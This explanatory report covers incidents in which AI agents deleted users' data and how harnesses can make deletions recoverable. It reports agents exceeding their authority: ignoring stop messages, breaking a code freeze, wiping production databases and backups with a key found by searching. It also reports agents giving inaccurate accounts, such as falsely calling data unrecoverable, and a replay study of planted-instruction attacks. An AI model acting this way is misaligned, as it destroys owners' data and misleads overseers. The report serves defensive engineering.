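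Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can process. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost as a result. CoClaw notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages she sent later. HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day* describes the emails as "bulk-trashed". If they went to a trash folder, this was a soft deletion and she could probably have restored them, but the reports don't establish whether they did.

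The television series, the second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, doesn't belong in a list of agent failures. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim about AI as disputed that same day. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI", according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). On 19 October *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported TV4's finding as a correction. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but its finding carries more weight because it is on the record and Aftonbladet's sources are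 anonymous. The editors still had the raw footage, but the backup had failed, so they had to cut the whole series again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

### What caused the deletions

In all five cases that did involve an agent, the agent had more authority than its task required. Yue's agent needed only to read her email. Baude's needed to edit only one set of notes, and the Reddit developer's needed to change only the test copy. Replit's agent was doing development work but could reach the live database. PocketOS's agent got its extra authority from a key it had found by searching, so nobody had knowingly given it permission to delete anything at Railway.

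Some of the agents misused their excess authority because they were mistaken about what they were deleting. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Windows script treated the junctions as ordinary folders. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an earlier error. The 700-gigabyte loss in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* involved a "variable collision", which usually means that a program has used one name for two different things.

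People make the same kind of mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer described having two conflicting volumes, deleting one with the same "volumeDelete" request, and finding that it held the live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an agent.

At PocketOS and in the Reddit case, the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the data, and the Reddit developer kept his project's history in a folder inside the project. These backups would have helped after a bad edit, but not after a command that deleted the whole volume or project folder.

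Most of these users had relied on a written instruction to prevent the loss, and the instructions failed for different reasons. Yue's may have dropped out of the conversation. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had broken a rule, but the rule it quoted banned destructive Git commands, and the agent had instead sent a request to a cloud provider. The Reddit developer's agent probably didn't register a conflict between the script and the order to leave the originals alone, because it had treated everything under the mirror as part of the copy. A more obedient model would not have prevented that loss, though it might have respected Lemkin's code freeze.

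The agents' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can tell users what they seem to want to hear. An angry user who asks for an explanation will usually get an apology. In the PocketOS case, Railway confirmed the request and the token, but only the agent's own text supports the claim that it guessed. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so its claim that it panicked also deserves little trust.

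### Did recovery depend on a copy the agent couldn't reach?

| Case | Surviving copy | Could the agent have deleted it? | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably Replit's own rollback data | Unclear | The database |
| PocketOS | Railway's disaster backups at another site | No | The database, after three days |
| Reddit developer | No current copy | The local history was in the deleted folder | Nothing reported |
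| Yue's inbox | Possibly a trash folder | Unclear | Not reported |
| Baude's notes | Dropbox's earlier versions | Apparently not | Everything |

The table mostly supports the idea that recovery depends on having a copy the agent cannot delete. Both users known to have had such a copy recovered their data, and the one user known to have had none reported no recovery. Replit may be an exception, because its agent might have been able to delete the rollback data too. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since people who recover their files may be more likely to report what happened.

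A copy only has to survive the command that does the damage. A recycle bin would have saved the Reddit developer's files even if the agent had permission to empty it. But an agent with that permission could still destroy the copy later, and Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going. The agent that deleted the home directory did so while trying to repair an error.

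An outside copy isn't enough if nobody offers to restore it. When antjanlaban asked for help, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Two weeks later, Railway said that it kept disaster backups for everyone and had used them to restore PocketOS's data. If those backups also covered antjanlaban's volume, a copy may have existed when the employee replied. Crane had complained in a public post that drew millions of views, while antjanlaban's forum thread closed without any mention of a recovery.

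The provider's copy may also protect against only one kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost the contents of a database through a command run inside it, and asked Railway for the same rescue as PocketOS. Railway replied that its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, and that this volume was intact and working as expected. The customer had saved a snapshot of the database's files before restarting it, and was trying to reconstruct the data from the log of recent changes.

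### How this differs from moderation

The usual measures of success don't count destroyed data for agents or moderators, so a test of only Baude's page numbers would not have caught the missing syllabus. But an agent's owner usually wanted the data and may try to recover it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. He knew what was missing, had the volume's identification number, and could prove that it was his. Nobody is in that position for an airstrike clip that a platform removed before anyone saw it.

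The hardest number to estimate in the keep-or-destroy rule for removed videos was the chance that anyone would ever need the copy. A company that loses its live database will almost certainly need a copy. How often an agent will delete the database is uncertain, but the company can learn more about that by testing.

Data loss can also harm people other than the owner. The rental firms and their customers had not chosen to use a coding agent, and most probably did not know that one had access to their bookings. People who appear in a removed video are in a similar position, because they have no say in how the platform stores it.

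### How often it happens

Published incidents don't show how often agents destroy data, because collections record some of the failures but not the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from a large total, and "damage" can include more than deleted data. Its list is useful as a source of cases to check.

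Even a perfect list of 188 deletions would leave the rate at which agents destroy data almost unknown. If users had run a billion tasks and one deletion in a hundred became public, agents would have destroyed data about once in 53,000 tasks. If users had run ten billion tasks and half of the deletions became public, the rate would be about one in 27 million. These assumptions are invented but not absurd, and the two rates differ by a factor of 500.

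Incident entries can be wrong or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". But the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page reports that Railway helped recover the data. Anyone who merged the two collections without checking for duplicates would count the event twice, with different outcomes.

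Users can also blame an agent for damage that something else caused. After a Railway outage in May 2026, siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that the company's AI agent had swapped a volume holding 433 megabytes of data for an empty one. Railway staff eventually replied that the data was still on the volume and that the outage had corrupted the database's log. As with the Swedish series, someone who read only the first report would have recorded this as a deletion by an agent.

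Counting reported cases is also a poor way to compare companies, because users will report more deletions by a popular coding agent than by an obscure one, even if the popular one is safer. Claude appears in many of these cases, but Gil also cites two users who said in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a production database and almost all the files on a Mac.

Laboratory tests can measure how often agents fail, because the researchers know how many tasks they ran. The 15.2 percent rate from the office tasks described earlier covers every unauthorised change, however trivial, so the rate of serious deletions must be lower. To be 95 percent confident that an agent destroys data less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a loss. At the same confidence level, the Reddit developer's ten successful jobs were consistent with a failure rate as high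 as 26 percent.

The test also has to resemble real use. Yue's small inbox never grew long enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there could not reveal the failure she described. When Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive replied that it should have been impossible and that the company had tests for this. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. Another company's agent carried out the PocketOS deletion through an older route that didn't have that review step.

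## Making an agent's deletions and overwrites recoverable

An agent's deletions and overwrites change the stored data, so recovery depends on a copy saved before the agent acts. Engineers call saving this copy prior-state capture.

### From the tool call to the purge

The work falls to the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its commands to tools, and to a separate store for the copies:

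1. Classify the action. Before the command runs, the harness works out what it would change and whether anyone could change it back.
2. Capture the prior state. The harness copies whatever the command will delete or overwrite.
3. Confirm the capture. It reads the copy back and compares its hash with the original's. If they differ, it treats the action as one that nobody can undo.
4. Act. The command runs, and the harness logs the copy's identification number and a hash of what the agent left behind.
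5. Keep the copy where the agent can't delete it. The agent's credentials allow it to add copies to the store but not to change or remove them.
6. Restore on request. The user or the agent asks, and a separate program checks for later changes and writes the data back.
7. Purge later, under separate authority. Someone who doesn't run the agent sets the retention period and holds the only credentials that can empty the store.

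The hardest part is deciding what to copy. If the agent is wrong about what a command will affect, a copy based on the same belief will miss the same files. If the Reddit developer's agent had first saved only the test copy, that backup would have passed every check and the live project would still have been lost. The harness should take a snapshot of the whole disk or database before running a script or a bulk deletion. It can save a single file when the tool can't affect anything else.

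A harness may also fail to recognise a deletion request that the agent sends directly to a cloud provider, as the PocketOS agent did, so the provider needs its own delay before deleting anything, however the request arrives.

The retention period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a loss. Thirty days is enough for a file someone opens every morning, but not for a tax record someone opens once a year.

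### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 to R4, according to what it would take to recover from them. The examples here are illustrations:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
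| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Booking a room with a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

An action counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or the person it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen the change, received anything because of it, or acted on it.

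Suppose an agent mistakenly changes the price of a $500 bicycle to $50. The shop's log contains the old price and the agent is allowed to edit prices, so for the first few minutes it can undo the change. Once a customer has ordered a bicycle for $50, the shop still has to deal with that order even if the agent restores the price.

Capture can move an action into class R1 because it records the earlier state. It can't provide the authority to restore that state or make an outsider forget what they learned. Waghmare and Sufi require whoever deploys the agent to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. If the capture fails, the action returns to its original class. A copy of a private file covers only that file, so it doesn't move a payment or a change to someone's access in the same call into R1.

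A tool's name is often not enough to classify it. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Similarly, whether closing a browser tab loses unsaved text depends on the browser and the type of text field. In tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a richer editor. The classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4 unless a trusted label from the toolmaker gives a different rating.

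### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry lists 333 tools as R0 and 115 as R4. The protocol has its own labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but they cannot express compensation. When the researchers converted those labels into classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools.

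The registry is a draft. Sufi reviewed 150 of its ratings and gave his own for 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were in a higher class. Agreement was worst for R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools that the registry had put there. A single reviewer who is also one of the paper's two authors can't settle which ratings are right, but an R1 label alone isn't enough reason to let an agent skip approval.

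The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see which actions different rules would have stopped for approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action that carried it out in 29. Their session guard would have stopped all 29. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. A simpler rule that requires approval before every write would have stopped 18.

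The whole difference comes from treating web page visits as possible leaks. If those visits count as ordinary reading, the guard also stops 18. The test concerned planted instructions, so it offers only indirect evidence about accidental deletions.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule, so sorting actions into five classes didn't reduce interruptions. A rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087, but it stopped only nine of the 29 attacks.

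### When someone else has changed the file since

Restoring a saved copy can also destroy data. Suppose an agent changes the budget in a shared event plan from $500 to $50, and an hour later a colleague adds a paragraph about the caterer. If someone then notices the mistake and restores the snapshot from before the agent's edit, this corrects the budget but deletes the colleague's paragraph.

One remedy is a conditional restore. The program compares the file's current hash with the hash of the version the agent left. If they match, nobody has edited the file since, and the program restores the old version. If they don't, it stops and asks a person.

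A three-way merge can often undo an agent's edit without asking the user, even if someone has changed the file since. The program starts from the version the agent left and finds the changes that would undo the agent's edit and the changes that led to the current file. Suppose the agent changed $500 to $50 on a budget line, and a colleague then added a paragraph further down. Restoring the $500 doesn't affect the new paragraph, so the program applies both changes. If the colleague had instead changed the $50 to $450, both changes would alter the same line, and the program would have to stop and ask.

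Waghmare and Sufi tried the three methods on four small text files, and all four gave the same results:

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole snapshot | Conditional restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Different paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops, with nothing erased | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
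| Same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops, with nothing erased | Stops, with nothing erased |

The same problem appears in other kinds of storage. If an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table restores the database's earlier state exactly but destroys the colleague's row. A measure that checks only whether the earlier state has been restored, as a simple reachability penalty might, would score this as a perfect recovery. In Git, if a colleague commits after the agent does, going back one commit removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place.

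Databases can restore a single row conditionally. For example, the instruction "set this price back to $500 if it is still $50" does nothing to a row that someone has since corrected. In the tests, this method restored the right row even when other rows had changed.

The researchers always finished one edit before starting the next, so they didn't test what happens if a colleague saves the file between the check and the restoration. A merge can also succeed but leave the file inconsistent. If the colleague had written "with only $50 we can't afford a caterer", the merged plan would contain that sentence alongside a $500 budget.

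Conditional restore seems the best default because its worst result is a delay. Merging suits text that a person will read afterwards. Anyone who needs the whole snapshot should restore it to a new folder, where it can't overwrite anything.

### Undoing a task with several steps

Many tasks change several systems in turn, and some of those changes have no exact inverse. In 1987, database researchers proposed a method for such cases called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

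*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. In its example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the agent cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. With invented fees of $20 for the train, nothing for the hotel and $150 for the flight, the user pays $170 and has no trip. The agent could avoid most of that by first checking the hotel most likely to be full and booking the flight, which costs the most to cancel, late in the sequence.

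Compensating for an action, such as by cancelling a booking, requires different records from restoring data. The agent has to save confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines, and which bookings depend on which. Deadlines matter because a booking that is free to cancel on Monday may cost its full price to cancel by Friday. SagaLLM keeps these records outside the model's conversation, along with an uneditable log of completed actions.

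Chang and Geng's evidence consists of case studies and doesn't include a success rate. In March 2025 they gave four models scheduling problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner. When a flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 made a new plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. The separate record of rules and past events is meant to prevent such lapses. The experiments involved imaginary journeys, so they don't show how well an agent cancels real bookings.

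*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services and undo their own failed repairs. The system records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and then compares a severity score with its starting value. The score adds up alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the commands in reverse order and the score returns to 15.

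The system refuses any action it cannot undo. It also replaces some dangerous actions with safer ones. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume. This substitution protects data better than the severity score does. Losing records triggers an alert only if something was using them, so a repair that deleted old customer files could lower the score and pass.

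With GPT-4o as the model, the system solved 9 of 13 test problems. It solved 2 with only one attempt, and 3 when it could try again but not undo the failed attempt first. Undoing failures therefore helped the agent do its job, at least in this small test, because each new attempt started from a cleaner state. With undo, each problem took about 13.5 minutes and cost 88 cents, compared with just over one minute and 16 cents for a single attempt. The guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time. If engineers or other programs are changing the same service, an undo can erase their work.

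POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, checks whether an agent's action can be undone before the agent takes it. It uses a handwritten list of which tools reverse which others to build a sequence of undo steps, and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The score for an exact inverse is the confidence that the list's author assigned to it. For a partial inverse, the system reduces that confidence by the expected loss, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10 percent give 0.81. A step with no inverse scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps, and the system blocks the tool call if that score is below 0.80.

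Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with mixed results. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because the system kept blocking returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to. On the airline tasks, a version that blocked almost every change did about as well as the full system, so the gain may have come from blocking in general rather than from the search for an inverse. The system never carries out the undo steps it finds, so nobody knows how many would work.

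For files and databases, a saved copy is more dependable than an inverse action worked out from a list. Once an action has reached an outside company, compensation is the only option. Searching for inverses is most useful for flagging actions that have neither a saved copy nor a way to compensate for them.

An agent may also have to go back because the user changes their mind partway through a task. *Revisable by Design* recommends going back only as far as the first completed action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed. If the agent sent an event's invitations at step 6 and the user changes the date after step 9, the agent keeps steps 1 to 5, sends a correction and plans again from there. In simulated tasks, this gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

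Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Apart from studies of agents that run cloud services, it found only one study of agent applications in production.

### What an agent's own memory should keep

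Agents also overwrite and discard their own records. Many keep notes between sessions and replace old notes with new ones or shorten them into summaries. The harness may also compress a long conversation during a session. Summer Yue believed her instruction to wait for approval disappeared this way.

Suppose an agent's record reads, "12 March, by phone: Dana in accounts asked us to send invoices to her until the audit ends in June." The agent shortens this to "Send invoices to Dana", and in September it is still sending them to her. The summary omits the date, the source and the expiry, so the agent can't tell that the instruction is out of date.

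*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists what a stored memory needs besides its content, including who authorised it, where it applies, whether it can change, where it came from, when the agent recorded it and which later decisions relied on it. Most memory systems explicitly record only the content. A memory that keeps a conclusion without its sources is hard to correct, because nobody can check the conclusion or find what else depended on it.

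The raw record should therefore stay in storage, with each summary pointing to the entries behind it. Agents usually summarise because a model can read only so much at once, but that doesn't limit how much they can store. A thousand sessions of 200,000 words each would take up a little over a gigabyte, which costs about a cent a month at the $10 per terabyte per month assumed earlier for removed videos. When a fact changes, the agent should keep the old entry and mark it as replaced.

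Some harnesses already offer partial recovery. *MatOS* (2026) mentions LangGraph, which saves checkpoints that an agent can return to, and DeepSeek's harness, which keeps an append-only log. Either can restore the agent's session, but recovering a file that the agent deleted from disk requires a separate copy of that file.

Rollback is still rare in research on agents with lasting memory. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any kind of rollback. Even the 27 may overstate the progress, because they include systems that reverse a stored fact, unwind a half-finished task or try to undo effects in the outside world, and the last kind is the rarest. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after something had corrupted the agent's state. The counts depend on which works Ding and colleagues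 found and how they classified them, but that can't explain such a large gap between retrieval and rollback.

Restoring the environment without restoring the agent's memory causes new errors. For example, an agent that picked up a key before a rollback may still believe it has the key. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns both the environment and the agent's account of its current situation to the checkpoint. The system keeps general lessons, such as which routes failed and why, and treats observations from the abandoned attempt as history that the agent has to check again. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer model decides whether it happens. The method raised average success rates on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points.

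The opposite mismatch, where the harness rolls back the agent but not the effects of its actions, is more dangerous. If the harness returns an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid a supplier, the agent may pay again. Ding and colleagues warn that the repeated request often differs slightly from the original, so the supplier's system may not recognise it as a duplicate. The harness should log every irreversible action outside the checkpoint. When the agent tries to repeat one, the harness can then return the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

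A permanent log can conflict with a person's right to have data erased. If a customer asks a company to forget her address, deleting the original entry leaves the address in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts. Links from each summary to its sources let the system find every derived copy and delete or rebuild it. Encrypting each person's entries with a separate key, as suggested earlier for archived videos, would let the company destroy those entries by deleting the key, without rewriting the log. But many users wouldn't know what to ask the company to erase. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, ChatGPT had created 96 percent of 2,050 memory entries without telling the user.

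### What recoverability costs

Storing copies of ordinary files is cheap. An agent that overwrites 2,000 files a day, averaging 50 kilobytes each, produces 3 gigabytes of copies in 30 days, which cost 3 cents a month to store at 1 cent per gigabyte. Copying a 500-gigabyte database in full before each of 20 risky commands a day would produce 300 terabytes in a month and cost $3,000. If 1 percent of the database changes each day, a month of snapshots that store only the changes takes 150 gigabytes and costs $1.50. Such snapshots usually share their unchanged data with the original, so losing the original can make them unusable. Keeping one full copy elsewhere protects against this and adds $5 a month.

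Capture can also interfere with the task. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and the harness moves the deleted files to another folder on the same disk, this frees no space until the files are purged. Here the harness has to move them to a different disk.

The session guard requested approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. Someone supervising 100 such runs a day would see about 157 requests and, at ten seconds each, spend 26 minutes on them. People who approve that many requests are likely to stop reading them. Capture should reduce the number, since an agent can change a restorable file without asking, but it hardly did so in the replay. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files qualified, and just one of those was in an ordinary run. The recorded agents mostly handled bookings, orders and messages, so capture would probably reduce requests more for a coding agent that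 mostly edits files.

Saved copies also preserve secrets that someone wanted to remove. When an agent deletes a password from a configuration file, the prior-state copy still contains it. The owner should change the password anyway, because anyone with access to the file may have seen it, and changing it makes the copy harmless. Personal data usually can't be changed this way, so if the user asked for a deletion in order to destroy the data, the harness should either skip the capture or keep the copy for only a few days, and tell the user which it has done.

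Undo may also make agents, or the people who configure them, less careful. If copies save 95 percent of what an agent wrongly deletes, it would have to make 20 times as many mistakes before permanent losses returned to their old level. But each recovery takes time, and customers may already have suffered, as they did while PocketOS had no bookings. The greater danger is that an agent that becomes careless with edits because they can be undone will be just as careless with emails and payments, which copies can't reverse. None of these studies measured whether that happens. A developer could test it by giving an agent the same tasks with and without telling it that copies exist, then comparing the number of destructive commands.

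The people who configure agents can increase the risk more directly by wrongly labeling an action R1. R1 actions don't need anyone's approval, so the wrong label removes the human check without providing a working undo. An action should keep its approval step until someone has restored real data after that action, using the tools and permissions that would be available in an emergency.

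## Testing whether removed material can be found and restored

A platform with a good retention schedule may still be unable to return a video when a court asks for it. In 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre took 96 systems offline, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that the government expected G-Drive to be difficult to recover without a backup.

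A platform can look for such gaps before anyone needs the files. It needs to check whether it can restore what it removed, whether its retention schedule keeps the right material, whether an investigator can find that material, and whether someone authorised every purge.

### Restore drills

In a restore drill, a tester asks for the return of removed items whose contents the tester already knows. Suppose the tester uploads 300 harmless clips from several kinds of account and privately keeps a copy and a hash of each. Moderators remove them through the normal process, blocking some during upload. The tester then asks for 100 clips at each of three times:

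- **After a day.** A missing clip probably means that the platform never saved it, which is most likely for blocked uploads.
- **After a month.** The video may have survived while a shorter timer deleted the server records that show who posted it and when.
- **Just before the purge.** By then a file may have decayed, someone may have lost its encryption key, or the purge may have run early.

The tester compares each returned file's cryptographic hash with the original's. A mismatch often means the platform kept only its compressed version. The tester also checks the upload time, account, caption and audience setting, and records how long the request took. After the purge, the tester requests a few of the purged files, and these requests should fail. If one succeeds, the purge missed a copy, and people who asked the platform to erase their data may have been misled.

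Even if all 300 clips come back intact, the tester can be only 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In the store of 22 million videos described earlier, a rate just under that limit could still mean about 220,000 unusable files. The tester should identify the test clips by a private list of hashes instead of a visible tag, so that the platform's software can't recognise them. The tester should also request some material removed in real cases, since the platform may treat new test accounts differently.

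An agent vendor can run the same drill on marked rows in a copy of a database. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes such a test on four database systems, in which the documented backup methods prevented any permanent loss of marked data. But on MySQL and MariaDB, the restored system still had an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. A drill should therefore check accounts and permissions as well as data.

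### How often restores fail in practice

The best government figures on backups measure how many organisations follow good practice, not how many restores fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, rates federal bodies' backups from level 0 to level 3. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 67 percent reached at least level 2 in the year to June 2025, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Under ASD's *Regular backups*, levels 1 to 3 all require staff to restore data in exercises. The ratings come mainly from the bodies' own survey answers.

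Most published failure rates come from companies that sell backup or security products. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Backblaze, a backup company, which found that about 20 percent of backups fail to restore completely. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 66 percent of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted used backups to recover it, and that 2 percent got nothing back. In Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), 28 percent of ransomware victims said they had recovered all the affected data, and 44 percent had recovered less than three quarters.

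The Sophos and Veeam surveys asked different questions, but both suggest that most victims recover something and far fewer recover everything. Attackers often damage backups, so these rates probably overstate how often an ordinary restore fails. Dell's *Resilience Debt* reports a 55 percent success rate for organisations that test recovery at least monthly and 35 percent for those that test infrequently. Testing may well help, but better-run organisations probably also test more often, which could explain part of the gap.

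A successful small restore is weak evidence that a large one will work. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that most restores in a study by the backup company Keepit were downloads of a single file. Forrester's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026) warns that many organisations test one component at a time, although a real failure can affect a whole data centre. It recommends a full exercise at least once a year and another after any major change. Only 40 percent of the 33 respondents to its question said their organisation ran some or all of its work from a backup site at least once a year.

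A platform that handles individual appeals well could struggle after a faulty model removes a million videos. At two minutes per restore, one at a time, 17 videos take about half an hour and a million take almost four years. At least one drill a year should therefore restore tens of thousands of files together, on a separate system so that nothing becomes public, and within a time limit. Venkitachalapathy and Kiwlekar, in *Validate recovery readiness with Amazon Backup restore testing*, give the example of a database owner who discovers in a crisis that a restore takes longer than the four hours allowed.

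### Reviewing a random sample of removals

Restore drills don't show whether the retention schedule keeps the right material. To test that, the platform can set aside a random sample of everything it removes and ask experts which items an investigator could use. The sample has to include blocked uploads and supposed spam, but it should leave out child sexual abuse material, which the law requires platforms to handle separately.

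Suppose the experts review a random sample of 3,000 of 6 million removals and find that nine have evidential value. That is 0.3 percent of the sample, which suggests about 18,000 such items among all the removals. Because the estimate depends on only nine finds, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8,200 to 34,200 items. If the experts find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, or 6,000 items.

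The labels on the nine items matter as much as the total. If three of them were labeled as spam and set to be purged after 90 days, the platform is probably about to purge around 6,000 useful items (interval about 1,200 to 17,500). That would be a strong reason to keep spam longer or improve the check before the purge.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly accept one worthless item in every 1,000, about three of the nine finds will be errors. A second reviewer can check the nine finds quickly, but to find evidence the first reviewer missed, they must go back through at least some of the other 2,991 items. At three minutes per item, the first review alone takes 150 hours. The platform should keep the whole sample for years, because a street scene that looks worthless today may later turn out to show a suspect.

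Choosing the sample more carefully gives a more precise estimate for the same work. Suppose 900,000 of the removals were for violence or extremism and contain nine tenths of the evidence. If the experts draw half their sample from that group and half from everything else, then weight the results by the size of each group, the margin of error shrinks by about a third.

### Searching with only a place and a date

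An investigator may know that a bomb hit a bakery in al-Bab in January 2014 but have no link, account name or copy of a video. A search test measures how many relevant clips someone can find with only that much information. The searcher should know the local language and should not have helped build the index.

The tester needs clips whose place and date are certain. Outside archives such as Mnemonic have such clips, and Mnemonic's monthly checks of saved links show which originals have gone offline. Suppose the tester chooses 50 clips that the platform confirms it removed. The tester looks for each one by perceptual hash and finds 40 in the platform's store. The searcher, using only places and dates, finds 30 of those 40. The platform has therefore lost ten clips and made another ten almost impossible to find, and these two problems need different fixes.

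Some search failures have simple causes. A town's name may appear as "al-Bab" in one caption, "Al Bab" in another, and in Arabic script in a third. If the index uses Universal Time, a clip posted at one in the morning in Syria will appear under the previous day. The tester should also count the irrelevant results, because finding 30 relevant clips among 20,000 results may take weeks.

### Tracing every purge to an authority

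A disposal audit checks whether someone had the authority to destroy each missing file. For each purge examined, the auditor should find the version of the retention schedule that applied, the date the retention period began, the officer who approved the purge, and proof that no hold was in force.

The auditor should start from the list of removals, because a purge log can't include a loss that nobody recorded. Suppose a platform removed 6 million videos. It still stores 3.6 million, has restored 150,000 to public view, and has purge records for 2.2 million. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. They may have disappeared when the platform closed whole channels or an engineer cleared a disk.

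An auditor should test holds on the live system by placing one on a marked file an hour before its purge is due. If the purge program copies the list of holds only once a day, a hold placed in the morning may not stop that night's purge. The auditor should also try to delete marked files early from several kinds of account. ASD's rules let backup administrators delete backups at level 2, and prevent them from doing so during the retention period only at level 3.

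### What the EU's database shows

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when the platforms remove or restrict a post, and to send each statement, without personal data, to a public database. In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, 43 percent of them for fully automated decisions.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database does not hold the removed content. Platforms can describe a decision as "removal" or "disabling access", but neither label shows whether a copy survives. Facebook, for example, kept the Myanmar material on the same servers after removing it. The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has no field for a kept copy or a purge date.

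Audits have found serious problems even with what the database does record. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X submitted 466,400 statements in that time, but its own transparency report counted about 2.05 million actions over a partly overlapping 54-day period. The automated share of TikTok's content removals was 95 percent in its statements but 45 percent, excluding advertisements, in its own report.

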